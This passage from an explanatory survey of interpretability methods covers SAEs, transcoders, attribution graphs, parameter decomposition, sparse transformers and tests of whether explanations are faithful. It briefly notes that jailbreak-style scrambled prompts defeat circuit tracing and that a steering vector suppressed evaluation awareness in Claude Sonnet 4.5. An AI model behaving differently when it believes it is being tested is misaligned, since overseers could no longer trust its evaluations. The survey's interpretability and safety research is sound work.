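Goodfire then changed the dictionary. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes a block-sparse featurizer, in which each dictionary entry is a block of several arrows instead of one. The encoder gives each block a short list of numbers. The simplest version keeps the k blocks whose lists have the greatest geometric length and sets the rest to zero.

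A block of two directions could represent all seven days of the week. Monday would be (1, 0) and Thursday (−0.90, 0.43). Both vectors have length 1, which indicates that a day of the week is present, and the two numbers give the day. These featurizers leave out the ReLU so that the numbers can be negative.

On artificial data made by adding up known low-dimensional shapes, the team's three versions of the block-sparse featurizer recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with about 53% for a standard SAE and 99% for the best possible method. Block-sparse featurizers assume exactly this structure, so performance on real models is better evidence.

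The team compared block sizes on DINOv3, an image model from Meta. Larger blocks always reconstruct activations better, so instead of comparing reconstruction scores, the team counted the bits needed to transmit an activation to a fixed accuracy. The total includes the bits for listing the active entries, giving their strengths and correcting the remaining error. Blocks save the most bits on listing the active entries. Specifying 6 active entries out of 12 means picking one of 924 combinations, which takes about 10 bits. If the 12 entries are grouped into 4 blocks of three and 2 blocks are active, there are only 6 combinations, and 3 bits are enough. The strengths take more bits as blocks grow, because the sender has to transmit every number in an active block.

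By this combined measure, blocks beat single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity level the team tried. Blocks of two to four directions worked best. Even when the team allowed blocks of 16, the average block used only about three dimensions. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun suggest this may be because images are projections of a three-dimensional world. If so, the number may be different for language.

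The team also returned to the curve detectors in InceptionV1, the image model with the cat-and-car neuron. In 2020 Nick Cammarata and others showed that a group of its neurons detect curved lines, each at a different angle. Researchers later used SAEs to find detectors for angles that the neurons didn't cover. The team found a single block that covered every angle in a continuous loop. It also contained patterns that repeat every 180 and 120 degrees. The 180-degree pattern explains why some of the original neurons responded equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down. In an image generator, moving through another block changed how a pretzel was twisted without turning it into a different object.

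### What counts as one unit

Cammarata also co-wrote *Structuring Sparsity*. About four months after it came out, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are mostly readable as they are. The two positions are compatible, because a neuron that detects curves at one angle has a clear meaning and is also one piece of a loop. But the two positions would lead a company to build different tools, and researchers have not agreed on how to decide whether the basic unit of a representation is the neuron, the direction, the block or the whole curve.

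Each of the available criteria has a known problem. Reconstruction can be good even when almost none of the true features have been found. Judging units by how readable their labels are favours small pieces, since "cold weather" is easier to recognise than a position on a scale. Counting bits gives a clear winner for DINOv3 only after someone has decided how much error to allow, which depends on the task. Fel and colleagues found that DINOv3 could still classify images when its activations kept 80% of their variance, while estimating depth needed about 90%. Wurgaft and colleagues note that almost any explanation can pass a test of whether a unit controls the model's behaviour if researchers may use units as complicated as they like. They propose allowing only coordinates along curves that fit the model's ordinary activations. That would rule out many bad explanations, though someone still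 has to choose which curve to fit.

There may also be no single right answer. Smith and colleagues doubt that models contain a true set of concepts, and Goodfire's post on block-sparse featurizers describes any featurizer as a hypothesis about how a model is organised that is unlikely to hold everywhere. A company can use several units at once if each is useful. An obvious next test for blocks would be DeepMind's harmful-intent task, where they would need to beat the linear probe's score.

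## Tracing how a model computes an answer

A direction for Texas in a model's activations shows what the model represents when it reads "Dallas", but not how it gets from there to "Austin". To explain that step, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected parts inside the model that together carry out one identifiable computation. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit more strictly, as the smallest part of a model's computation that performs a specific task. Some teams build circuits from single neurons, as Arora and colleagues did for subject-verb agreement. Anthropic has built them from learned features, Goodfire has tried splitting up the weights, and OpenAI has trained models whose circuits should be easier to read.

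### A readable substitute for the neurons

A sparse autoencoder is of limited use for tracing. It describes the activations at one place in the network, and the MLP that turns those activations into the next ones is as hard to read as before. A transcoder describes that step instead. It takes the list of numbers that goes into an MLP and predicts the list that comes out. If x is the input, y is the MLP's real output and ŷ is the prediction, then

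a = JumpReLU(Ex)

ŷ = Da

JumpReLU sets every number below a learned threshold to zero, so a is a list of feature activations, few of which are above zero. Training reduces the error ‖y − ŷ‖² and, as with a sparse autoencoder, penalises using many features at once.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025), the Anthropic paper that set out the method, used cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This shortens the explanation when a model repeats the same information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. But the single-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other in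 turn, and if the model really works that way, the cross-layer graph leaves this out.

The team trained transcoders with up to 10 million features on a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They then replaced all of the small model's MLPs with its largest transcoder. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's about half the time. The test was fairly hard because the team used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

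### From Dallas to Austin, step by step

The substitute disagrees with the original model half the time, which makes it a poor guide to any particular answer. So Ameisen and colleagues add an error term at every layer and token for each prompt they study, equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong there. They also fix the attention shares and rescaling factors at the values the original model computed. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. These changes guarantee the match, so it isn't evidence that the features are correct.

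Fixing these values makes the effect of one feature on a later one easy to calculate:

direct effect = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two

The weight measures how well the vector the earlier feature writes, after attention has moved it between tokens, matches the vector the later feature reads with. All the direct effects on a feature add up to the input to its JumpReLU.

Take the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and suppose that a feature labelled "say Austin" is active on the last token. It raises the probability of "Austin". These figures for its inputs are invented:

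| Source | Activation | Weight | Direct effect on "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Dallas | 5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Many weaker features | | | 0.5 |
| Error terms | | | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 6.5 |

The Texas feature also has inputs. If 5 of its 6 units come from the Dallas feature, then Dallas accounts for five sixths of Texas's effect, or 2.5 units, in addition to its own direct effect of 1.0. Dallas therefore accounts for 3.5 of the 6.5 units, and about 70% of that goes through Texas. The rest is a shortcut, as if the model had learned to associate Dallas with Austin.

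An attribution graph is a diagram of all these effects for one prompt, from the input tokens to the output. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, August 2025) reports one for Gemma 2 2B and the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Dallas activated Texas features, which led to features for saying "Austin", so this weak model worked through the intermediate step. The graph also had shortcuts straight from Dallas to Austin.

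The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. A pruning program multiplies the effects along every path to the output, much as in the calculation above, and discards the parts with the least influence. With the default settings, this removes about nine tenths of the nodes (the features, tokens and error terms) and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by only about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

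Researchers then label the features and group those that have the same role in this prompt. In one of Anthropic's examples, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but it mattered only that the word began with D. The team tried to automate the grouping but found no method that was good enough, so two researchers could draw rather different simplified diagrams from the same graph.

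So far this is a hypothesis about the original model, which the researcher has to test by changing that model's activations. Anthropic usually sets a group of features to the negative of their normal values. For Texas, that would change its effect on "say Austin" from 3 to −3 and reduce the total input to "say Austin" to 0.5. If the JumpReLU threshold is 1, "say Austin" would switch off, while "say a capital" should stay on. Setting Texas to zero would leave a total of 3.5, and the model might still answer "Austin" because of the shortcut.

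Such predictions were only partly reliable in one of Anthropic's own tests, in which Haiku added 36 and 59. The model appeared to use two paths at once. One computed the final digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and the other estimated the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 with high confidence, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the answer was 91. The graph's predictions were correct about the last digit changing and the first staying the same, but less reliable about what the new digit would be.

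### When the graphs don't explain enough

According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party set of notes on Anthropic's work, the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about 25% of prompts. That is a decent rate for exploratory research, where researchers can move on to another prompt, but not for a team that has to explain one particular incident. Anthropic acknowledged this limit when it released its software, and *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that the graphs "(partially)" reveal a model's steps.

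One reason tracing fails is that error terms affect later features but have no inputs a researcher could trace. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had seen little text like this in training. Jailbreaks often look strange too, so the method may work worst on some of the prompts a safety team most wants to understand.

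A different problem is that the method fixes the attention shares, so a graph can show what information moved from one token to another but not why attention linked those tokens. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" came earlier. It omits that attention picked out "Sally" because the word before it, "Aunt", matches the current word. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered B because attention had gone to B, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct.

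*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added this missing step four months later. An attention score comes from multiplying a query by a key, so a researcher can split it into contributions from pairs of features, one on each of the two tokens. For Aunt Sally, a pair might be "this word is Aunt" and "the word before this was Aunt". The number of pairs makes this difficult. The largest transcoder for Haiku averaged 235 active features per token, which could mean about 55,000 pairs for each head and each pair of tokens. A behaviour may also be spread over several heads.

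The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a feature's inactivity can be the reason for an answer. Anthropic found "can't answer" features in Haiku that other features switch off when the question is about a person the model has learned about. To explain why the model gives a made-up answer about an unfamiliar person, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were off. The team found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a fictional person, Michael Batkin, which worked because they already had an idea of what to look for.

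A transcoder may also reach the right output by a different route from the model's. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features in the real model and compared the effects on other features with the strength of influence shown in the graph. The correlation was 0.72, which is high enough to be useful, but the predictions became much less accurate when they followed a change through many layers.

### What other laboratories found

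By August 2025 several groups had rebuilt the method, and users of the Neuronpedia website had generated more than 7,000 graphs. Lindsey and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode (the company behind Neuronpedia), reported that the graphs for smaller open models were mostly sensible, but contained some features that nobody could interpret and left out some steps.

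Researchers at Goodfire, for example, gave GPT-2 the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should continue with a number above 11. One feature was active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, and it made larger numbers more likely and smaller ones less likely. Others promoted large numbers whatever the starting year. Another promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. An earlier study had described the same behaviour differently, and the researchers suspected that transcoders favour narrow features because of how they are trained.

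Tracing a computation can also shatter a curve into separate features, as in the work on manifolds. Language models seem to place numbers on a helix, but attribution graphs for addition show something more like a lookup table, with separate features for combinations such as a 6 and a 9. Both descriptions may predict the same answers, but a researcher who had only the lookup table wouldn't learn about the helix and might make worse predictions about the effects of changing the model.

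The groups also checked some of Anthropic's engineering choices. In GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders performed better than single-layer ones even with about the same number of parameters. But the single-layer ones weren't dramatically worse, which matters for teams with little money because cross-layer transcoders need more memory and computing power. Newer versions of the method, including one that covers attention, had not yet been reproduced on open models.

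### Splitting the weights

Transcoders give a readable substitute for part of a model, but researchers must then check whether the substitute works in the same way. Goodfire's Lee Sharkey and his colleagues prefer to divide up the original weights. Sharkey calls their first method, from early 2025, a sort of "model unmerging", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. The researchers treat a network as if it were many specialised networks merged together, and try to separate them.

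*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which describes the second version, sets three requirements for the components. They must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed to reproduce the model's behaviour on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Components that don't add up to the weights may have nothing to do with the model. If every input needed all the components, dividing the network into them would explain nothing. Without the simplicity requirement, a researcher could call the whole network one component.

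As a made-up example, the matrix with rows (3, −1) and (1, 3) is the sum of two components. Component A has rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), and component B has rows (2, −2) and (−1, 1).

| Input | Output of A | Output of B | Output of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (0, 0) | (2, 4) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (4, −2) | (4, −2) |

Component A uses the sum of the two inputs, and component B uses the difference. For the input (1, 1), the difference is zero, so a researcher can delete B without affecting the output, even though doing so changes all four weights in the matrix. Examining the weights one at a time would not reveal what each component does.

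Nobody knows a real network's components in advance, so a training procedure has to find them. A separate network estimates each component's importance for each token, from 0 to 1. The procedure then shrinks the components and checks whether the model's output stays the same. It may multiply a component of importance 0 by any number from 0 to 1, but must leave a component of importance 1 unchanged. The 2025 method is called stochastic because it picks these multipliers at random. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* compares this to Jenga, the game in which players pull blocks out of a tower without making it fall.

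Trying many combinations is important because components can cancel out. Suppose one adds 5 to the score for "Austin" and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, which might suggest that neither matters, but removing either one alone changes the score. Random removal also keeps the procedure from creating a separate component for every training text. Each such component could reproduce the right output for its text without showing researchers anything about how the model works. Random removal prevents this because it leaves components for other texts partly switched on, which spoils the output.

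The first method stored each component as a list with one number for every weight in the model, which is impractical for a large model. The second split each weight matrix into pieces like A and B, each defined by one list for reading and one for writing. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072 numbers, a piece takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. Even so, the 2025 paper covered only models slightly larger than those in the first paper.

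### A whole language model in pieces

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, May 2026) applied the method to a complete language model. The model is small, with four layers and 67 million parameters, and the team trained it themselves on a public collection of text. They still shrank pieces at random, but also searched for the combination of removals that would do the most damage. They also added a penalty for pieces needed for many inputs, because some pieces seemed to combine two unrelated jobs.

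The team divided the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 came into use. An average token needed 205 of those in use, or roughly 2%. The pieces were about as easy to interpret as the features of transcoders trained in the usual way. When the researchers varied the number of pieces available from half to four times the original 38,912, the number in use (counted slightly differently) stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders given larger dictionaries kept splitting their features, a familiar problem with dictionaries.

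The decomposition is less impressive as a copy of the model. With all its pieces switched on, it predicted text almost as well as the original, but with only the pieces it marked as needed, it did about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. When each method used its usual training, the decomposition still needed fewer active parts than transcoders for the same accuracy. When the team trained both with the same objectives, the decomposition no longer had a clear lead, though the transcoders did worse on tests that differed from their training.

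The method may help most with attention. Researchers usually study one attention head at a time, but Bushnaq and colleagues' pieces can cover all the heads in a layer. In the second layer, one piece of the query weights and one of the key weights together made several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing other query pieces had hardly any effect. Another pair of pieces detected phrases such as "it is", though the pair also responded when "it" and "is" belonged to different sentences.

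The team then built attribution graphs from the pieces and found that a small circuit can easily mislead. For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. An ordinary search found six pieces that were enough to predict the word. Some carried the information that a princess is female to the next token, and the others identified "lost" as a verb that a pronoun may follow. With only these pieces, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

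The circuit gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does, which should be a warning. Its six pieces push the model towards "her", but other pieces hold back the competing words. When the search for damaging settings could leave some of the other pieces partly on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The team therefore repeated the search for a circuit with this test built in, and the new circuit kept 150 pieces. Under the same kind of attack, it still gave "her" a probability of 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that much of the published work on circuits has the same weakness as the six-piece circuit.

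Still, 150 may not be the true size of the circuit, because a determined search can exploit tiny effects that would never matter in practice. The paper acknowledges that complete resistance to such a search would be too strict a standard, and its decomposition is far from meeting that standard. After 20 steps of the damaging search, the outputs differed from the original model's by 0.83 on a standard measure, and after 320 steps they differed by 40. For comparison, setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives a difference of 67.

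### Editing, and the cost of going further

If a piece of a model's weights does one thing, an engineer should be able to change what it does by hand. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They edited its output so that the model would predict "o" next, turning every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects. For comparison, they also changed the same weight matrix with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to the weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA changed predictions on unrelated text more than the manual edit did, but with 947 it did better than the manual edit on every measure. They say they picked a task that suited their method.

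Goodfire claims that it made a model forget German while keeping its Dutch. This would be a hard test because the two languages have so much in common. However, no title in Goodfire's list of its research from June 2026 mentions such an experiment. To judge the claim, outsiders would need the model's scores in both languages before and after the change, and a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning.

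The announcement of the work, narrated by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), calls parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale to models people care about". This is a prediction, since a trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2 is about 15,000 times the size of the one Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. The 38,912 pieces also contain more numbers than the 28 million weights they describe, which exclude the model's lookup table. The total is between 60 and 150 million, or two to five times as many, depending on how many pieces belong to the larger matrices. The method also needs a network that estimates importance and repeated runs for the damaging search. The researchers want a more efficient version, and suggest decomposing a model only for a narrow set of texts when a team has a narrow question.

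### Training a model to have readable circuits

OpenAI's researchers tried to avoid the problem by training transformers in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, November 2025). For each of a set of simple Python coding tasks, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

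One of the tasks is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit first detects the opening quotation mark and whether it is single or double. An attention head later copies that type from the opening mark to the end of the text, and the model predicts the matching mark. A person can check every connection in this explanation, but nobody can do that for a transcoder graph with thousands of connections.

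Setting more weights to zero in a model of a given size makes its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the OpenAI team had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The team estimates that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and use as an ordinary model of the same ability. At the lower figure, a $10 million training run would instead cost $1 billion. No company is likely to build its main product this way, so the work is more useful for learning what circuits look like. OpenAI has also tried training sparse models to imitate ordinary ones, and describes the results as preliminary.

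Giving a model few connections doesn't guarantee that each one has a clear purpose. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimer (2026) found that between 12 and 31% of the weights in such a model have a single short description of what they are for. That share is surprisingly high, because researchers don't normally expect individual weights to mean anything, but it leaves more than two thirds without such a description in a model designed to be readable.

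### From single prompts to a general account

An attribution graph can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin, but not how it stores capitals in general. Lindsey and colleagues compare such graphs to a record of one run of a program. Graphs from many prompts could be combined to give a more general account, but matching their features is difficult. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. Each prompt used its own selection of narrower features, so merging the graphs by matching features would understate how much the twelve have in common. The features were even narrower in larger transcoders.

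Another approach is to study the transcoder's weights, which are the same for every prompt. This worked for addition once the researchers restricted the analysis to features that were active on two-digit sums. They could then see that features for numbers ending in 5 received input from features for "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and so on. Elsewhere the results were much harder to interpret. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together, in which case the weight has no effect. Researchers can filter out these weights by keeping only those between features that are often active together. But that would also remove weights through which one feature suppresses another, since the two would rarely be active at the same time.

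Parameter decomposition might make it easier to combine circuits from different prompts, because it uses the same pieces for every prompt. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced "princess" with "prince", 95 of the 150 pieces in the first circuit appeared at the same place in the second, including those that respond to the verb. If unneeded pieces are harmless in any combination, a researcher can add together the circuits for two prompts and the result should work on both. Repeating this for more prompts could eventually give an account of a whole skill, such as choosing pronouns. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether their decomposition is robust enough for that. Even if it is, the graphs would show only how strongly each piece affects the next on the prompts studied, and nobody could use them to calculate the model's answer to a new prompt without running the model.

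## Testing whether an explanation is true

An explanation of a model can be plausible but false. Suppose a researcher labels a direction "Texas" because it is strongly active on her prompts about Texas. If those prompts all mention cattle, the direction may represent cattle instead. Even if the label is right, later layers may never use the direction, or may use it only on prompts like hers.

Researchers can catch many of these mistakes by checking whether the explanation predicts new cases, changing the part of the network it describes, and comparing the result with a simple baseline and an untrained network. They should also look for rival explanations that pass the same checks.

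### Predicting new cases

A good explanation should help someone predict what the model does on prompts that weren't used to find it. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring this by asking people to predict a model's answers with and without the explanation. If they are right 60% of the time without it and 75% with it, the explanation improves their accuracy by 15 percentage points. Such studies are expensive, so researchers more often check whether a circuit still works when they change the prompts.

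A standard task for testing explanations uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested the faithfulness of circuits for this task in GPT-2 on several kinds of sentence. By the usual convention, a score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. One automatic method used sentences about two people to find a circuit that scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three people. The circuit therefore explained little even on the sentences used to find it. A circuit found using sentences with filler did better on the plain two-person sentences, scoring 0.33.

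Other circuits stay more consistent when the input changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work on subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B, where the circuit was highly consistent between English and Spanish. It also cites evidence that different wordings of the Mary and John task lead to systematically different circuits, so a researcher can't assume that a circuit covers a task just because it covers one template.

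### Patching an activation

Activation patching tests whether a part of the model affects the answer. Take the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The researcher measures the model's preference for the right answer by subtracting its score for "Springfield" from its score for "Austin", and gets 4.0. When she changes "Dallas" to "Chicago", the preference falls to −1.0. She then runs the Chicago prompt again, but replaces the output of one attention head with the output she recorded on the Dallas prompt. The rest of the model computes as usual, and the preference rises to 2.5. (The numbers are invented.)

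share recovered = (2.5 − (−1.0)) / (4.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.5 / 5.0 = 70%

On this pair of prompts, restoring one head alone undoes 70% of the change, and the model ranks "Austin" higher again. Another part might also recover 70% by itself, so these percentages don't have to add up to 100% and don't measure each part's share of the computation. The test also can't detect parts that do the same thing in both runs, such as those that recognise a question about capitals, because swapping identical activations changes nothing.

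The percentage becomes unreliable when the altered prompt barely changes the preference. If the preference had fallen only from 4.0 to 3.9 and the patch had raised it to 4.2, the formula would give 300%.

The researcher should also run the test in reverse, by putting the head's output from the Chicago prompt into the Dallas run. Suppose the preference falls only from 4.0 to 3.5, or 10% of the original difference. A likely reason is that a backup part carries the same information, so the model can manage without the head. Someone who had run only this version would have concluded that the head hardly matters. The two versions of the test give opposite results depending on how the parts work together:

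| How two parts produce the answer | Restore one part in the altered run | Corrupt one part in the original run |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both | Recovers nothing | Loses the answer |
| Either is enough | Recovers the answer | Loses nothing |

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that when a model needs every part of a circuit, corrupting parts identifies all of them, but restoring parts identifies only the last one.

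Interventions can also push a model into a state that it never reaches by itself, as steering straight across the circle of days did. Setting a neuron's activation to zero does this if the activation normally varies between 8 and 12, and the resulting damage may reveal little about what the neuron does. Activations from another prompt are more realistic, but the combination can still be strange, with one head responding to Dallas while the others respond to Chicago. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with ones from other inputs "disagree completely about the same neurons", so a result that appears with only one kind of replacement deserves little trust.

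Patching can test what information a part carries as well as whether the part matters. If the head carries only the name of the state, replacing its output on the Dallas prompt with its output on a prompt about Houston should not change the answer. If the swap spoils the answer, the head carries something more than the state. Causal scrubbing is a method based on the idea that swapping activations the explanation treats as equivalent should not change the model's behaviour. An interchange intervention swaps in an activation that should change the answer. With the head's output from a prompt about Miami, for example, the model should answer "Tallahassee".

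### Faithfulness and completeness

The same tests work on whole circuits. Researchers often call a circuit faithful if it is both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. For sufficiency, they replace the activations of everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. For necessity, they replace the circuit and see how much disappears. In the versions that Barez and colleagues give,

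sufficiency = performance with only the circuit / normal performance

necessity = 1 − performance without the circuit / normal performance

Suppose a model's average preference for the right answer is 4.0, and that it falls to 3.0 when only the circuit is kept and to 2.4 when the circuit is removed. The circuit is then 75% sufficient, because it preserves 3.0 of the 4.0, but only 40% necessary, because removing it loses 1.6. One would expect this if the model had backups for the circuit. Barez and colleagues say that circuits typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and are rarely small, sufficient and necessary at once.

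A high sufficiency score can also be a sign that a circuit is incomplete. The six-piece circuit for "The princess lost her crown" would score 153% if sufficiency were measured by the probability of "her", because the circuit leaves out the parts that support other words.

Completeness concerns how much of the model's behavior the circuit leaves unexplained. A circuit that explains 75% of the behavior on average might explain three quarters of it on every prompt, or all of it on three quarters of the prompts and none on the rest. The second case is worse for a safety team, because the unexplained prompts may include the ones it is worried about. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the share of prompts on which the circuit has a meaningful effect.

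Removing a circuit may damage the behaviour because it damages the whole model. To rule this out, researchers can remove a random set of parts as large as the circuit for comparison, and check that the model still does unrelated tasks without the circuit.

### Simple baselines and benchmarks

An explanation that passes all these tests may be no more useful than something simpler. For example, an ordinary linear probe beat sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in Google DeepMind's comparison. Barez and colleagues complain that many papers don't adequately compare their methods with behavioural tests, single neurons or random activations.

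Benchmarks make such comparisons routine by giving every method the same tasks. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests how well methods find the parts of a model that matter for a task. AxBench tests how well methods steer a model towards a given concept, such as a topic to bring up, and whether they can detect that concept in text. SAEBench covers only SAEs and combines reconstruction scores with practical tasks such as removing gender bias.

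SAEs did poorly in the first results, from 2025. On AxBench, asking for the concept in the prompt steered models better than any method that changed their activations, and SAEs were not competitive at steering or detection. On MIB, SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons for locating the variables in a computation. A method trained with labels for those variables did best.

These results matter most to a company that wants what the benchmarks measure. For a customer who wants a chatbot to write about gardening, a prompt is probably enough. But a prompt is a poor substitute for the steering vector that suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because telling a model that it isn't being tested might well increase that awareness. Like DeepMind's comparison, the benchmarks also favour methods that are given the concept in advance.

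### A network that has learned nothing

If a method produces equally convincing explanations for a network with random weights, those explanations can't be good evidence about what the network learned in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They compared trained Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with three random versions of each. One was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. One of these two kept the trained model's tables for converting tokens to and from lists of numbers.

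The researchers also needed a case where the method should fail, so they gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token. The same word therefore had a different input each time it appeared.

Most of the SAEs were trained on 100 million tokens of text. Their dictionaries had 64 times as many entries as the residual stream has numbers, and 32 entries could be active at once. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 entries from each SAE. It then used each description to judge whether the correct tokens had been marked in passages of text.

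In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise version scored close to chance. Measures of how well the SAEs rebuilt activations were also broadly similar for trained and random networks. The trained version had a clearer lead in the smallest model. Ten times as much training text gave similar results in the two models where the team tried it.

The likely reason is that a random network still turns each word into a consistent pattern, which an SAE can find. In one random network, an entry responded to "Stark" in phrases such as "Tony Stark" and "Starkville". Llama described it as responding to nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. The entry had only picked out a string of letters, although the description sounds like a discovery about the model.

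Heap and colleagues did distinguish the trained models from the random ones by measuring how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if these layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random models, most entries kept responding to one or a few tokens.

The team concludes that the common scores are useful but insufficient, and that researchers should routinely compare against random networks. The difference in spread suggests that SAEs do learn something from trained models, and the team does not claim otherwise. The result is a problem mainly for anyone who relies on an average readability score. The same check would help in judging Nick Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, because the figure would mean much less if an untrained copy scored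 nearly as high.

### Several explanations that all pass

Sometimes two different explanations pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for the researchers to list and test every candidate explanation. The tasks were simple logical functions, such as deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. It could also check whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. Both methods give the same answers, so only examining the network's internals could reveal which one it uses.

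The team found that a network's internals could support more than one explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Different algorithms also scored perfectly on an interchange test of the same network, and a single algorithm could match several sets of directions in the network's activations.

Networks this small may have unusually many explanations, because they have so little behaviour that could rule any out. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* examines the same question in ordinary language models from three families. It takes the group of neurons that a researcher would report for a natural-language question and tests every subset, to see how much of the group is necessary and whether separate parts are each sufficient on their own. This is practical only for small groups,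 since 10 neurons have 1,024 subsets and 30 have over a billion.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a definition of non-uniqueness that works at any size. A model has strongly non-unique circuits for a task if two circuits both come close to the model's accuracy but share few connections. Overlap is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 100 connections each that share 20 would have an overlap of 20/180, or 11%.

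Two circuits with little overlap may both be real, because models sometimes run more than one algorithm for a task at the same time. A researcher who finds only one of them has a partial explanation. Williams and colleagues also argue against assuming that a network has one correct breakdown into parts. Biologists describe an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on what they want to know. Similarly, a description in terms of neurons and one in terms of curves can both be good if they help people predict and change what the model does.

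This is reasonable as long as the two descriptions agree about what the model will do. If one predicts a change will switch off a dangerous behaviour and the other predicts it won't, someone has to make the change and check. Careful researchers can also miss a better explanation for years. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues proposed an account of how small networks learn a type of abstract algebra. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader account that included them.

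### What a proof can guarantee

All the tests so far use a limited number of prompts. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) instead tried to prove something about every input within a certain range. They study SAEs and transcoders, which they treat as readable replacements for parts of a model.

They first attacked these replacements by rewording the input. The table shows how much the lists of the 20 most active features before and after rewording overlap, averaged over the layers. The score is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, so if 15 of the 20 features remain, the score is 15/25 = 0.60.

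| Model and replacement | One word changed to a synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.54 |
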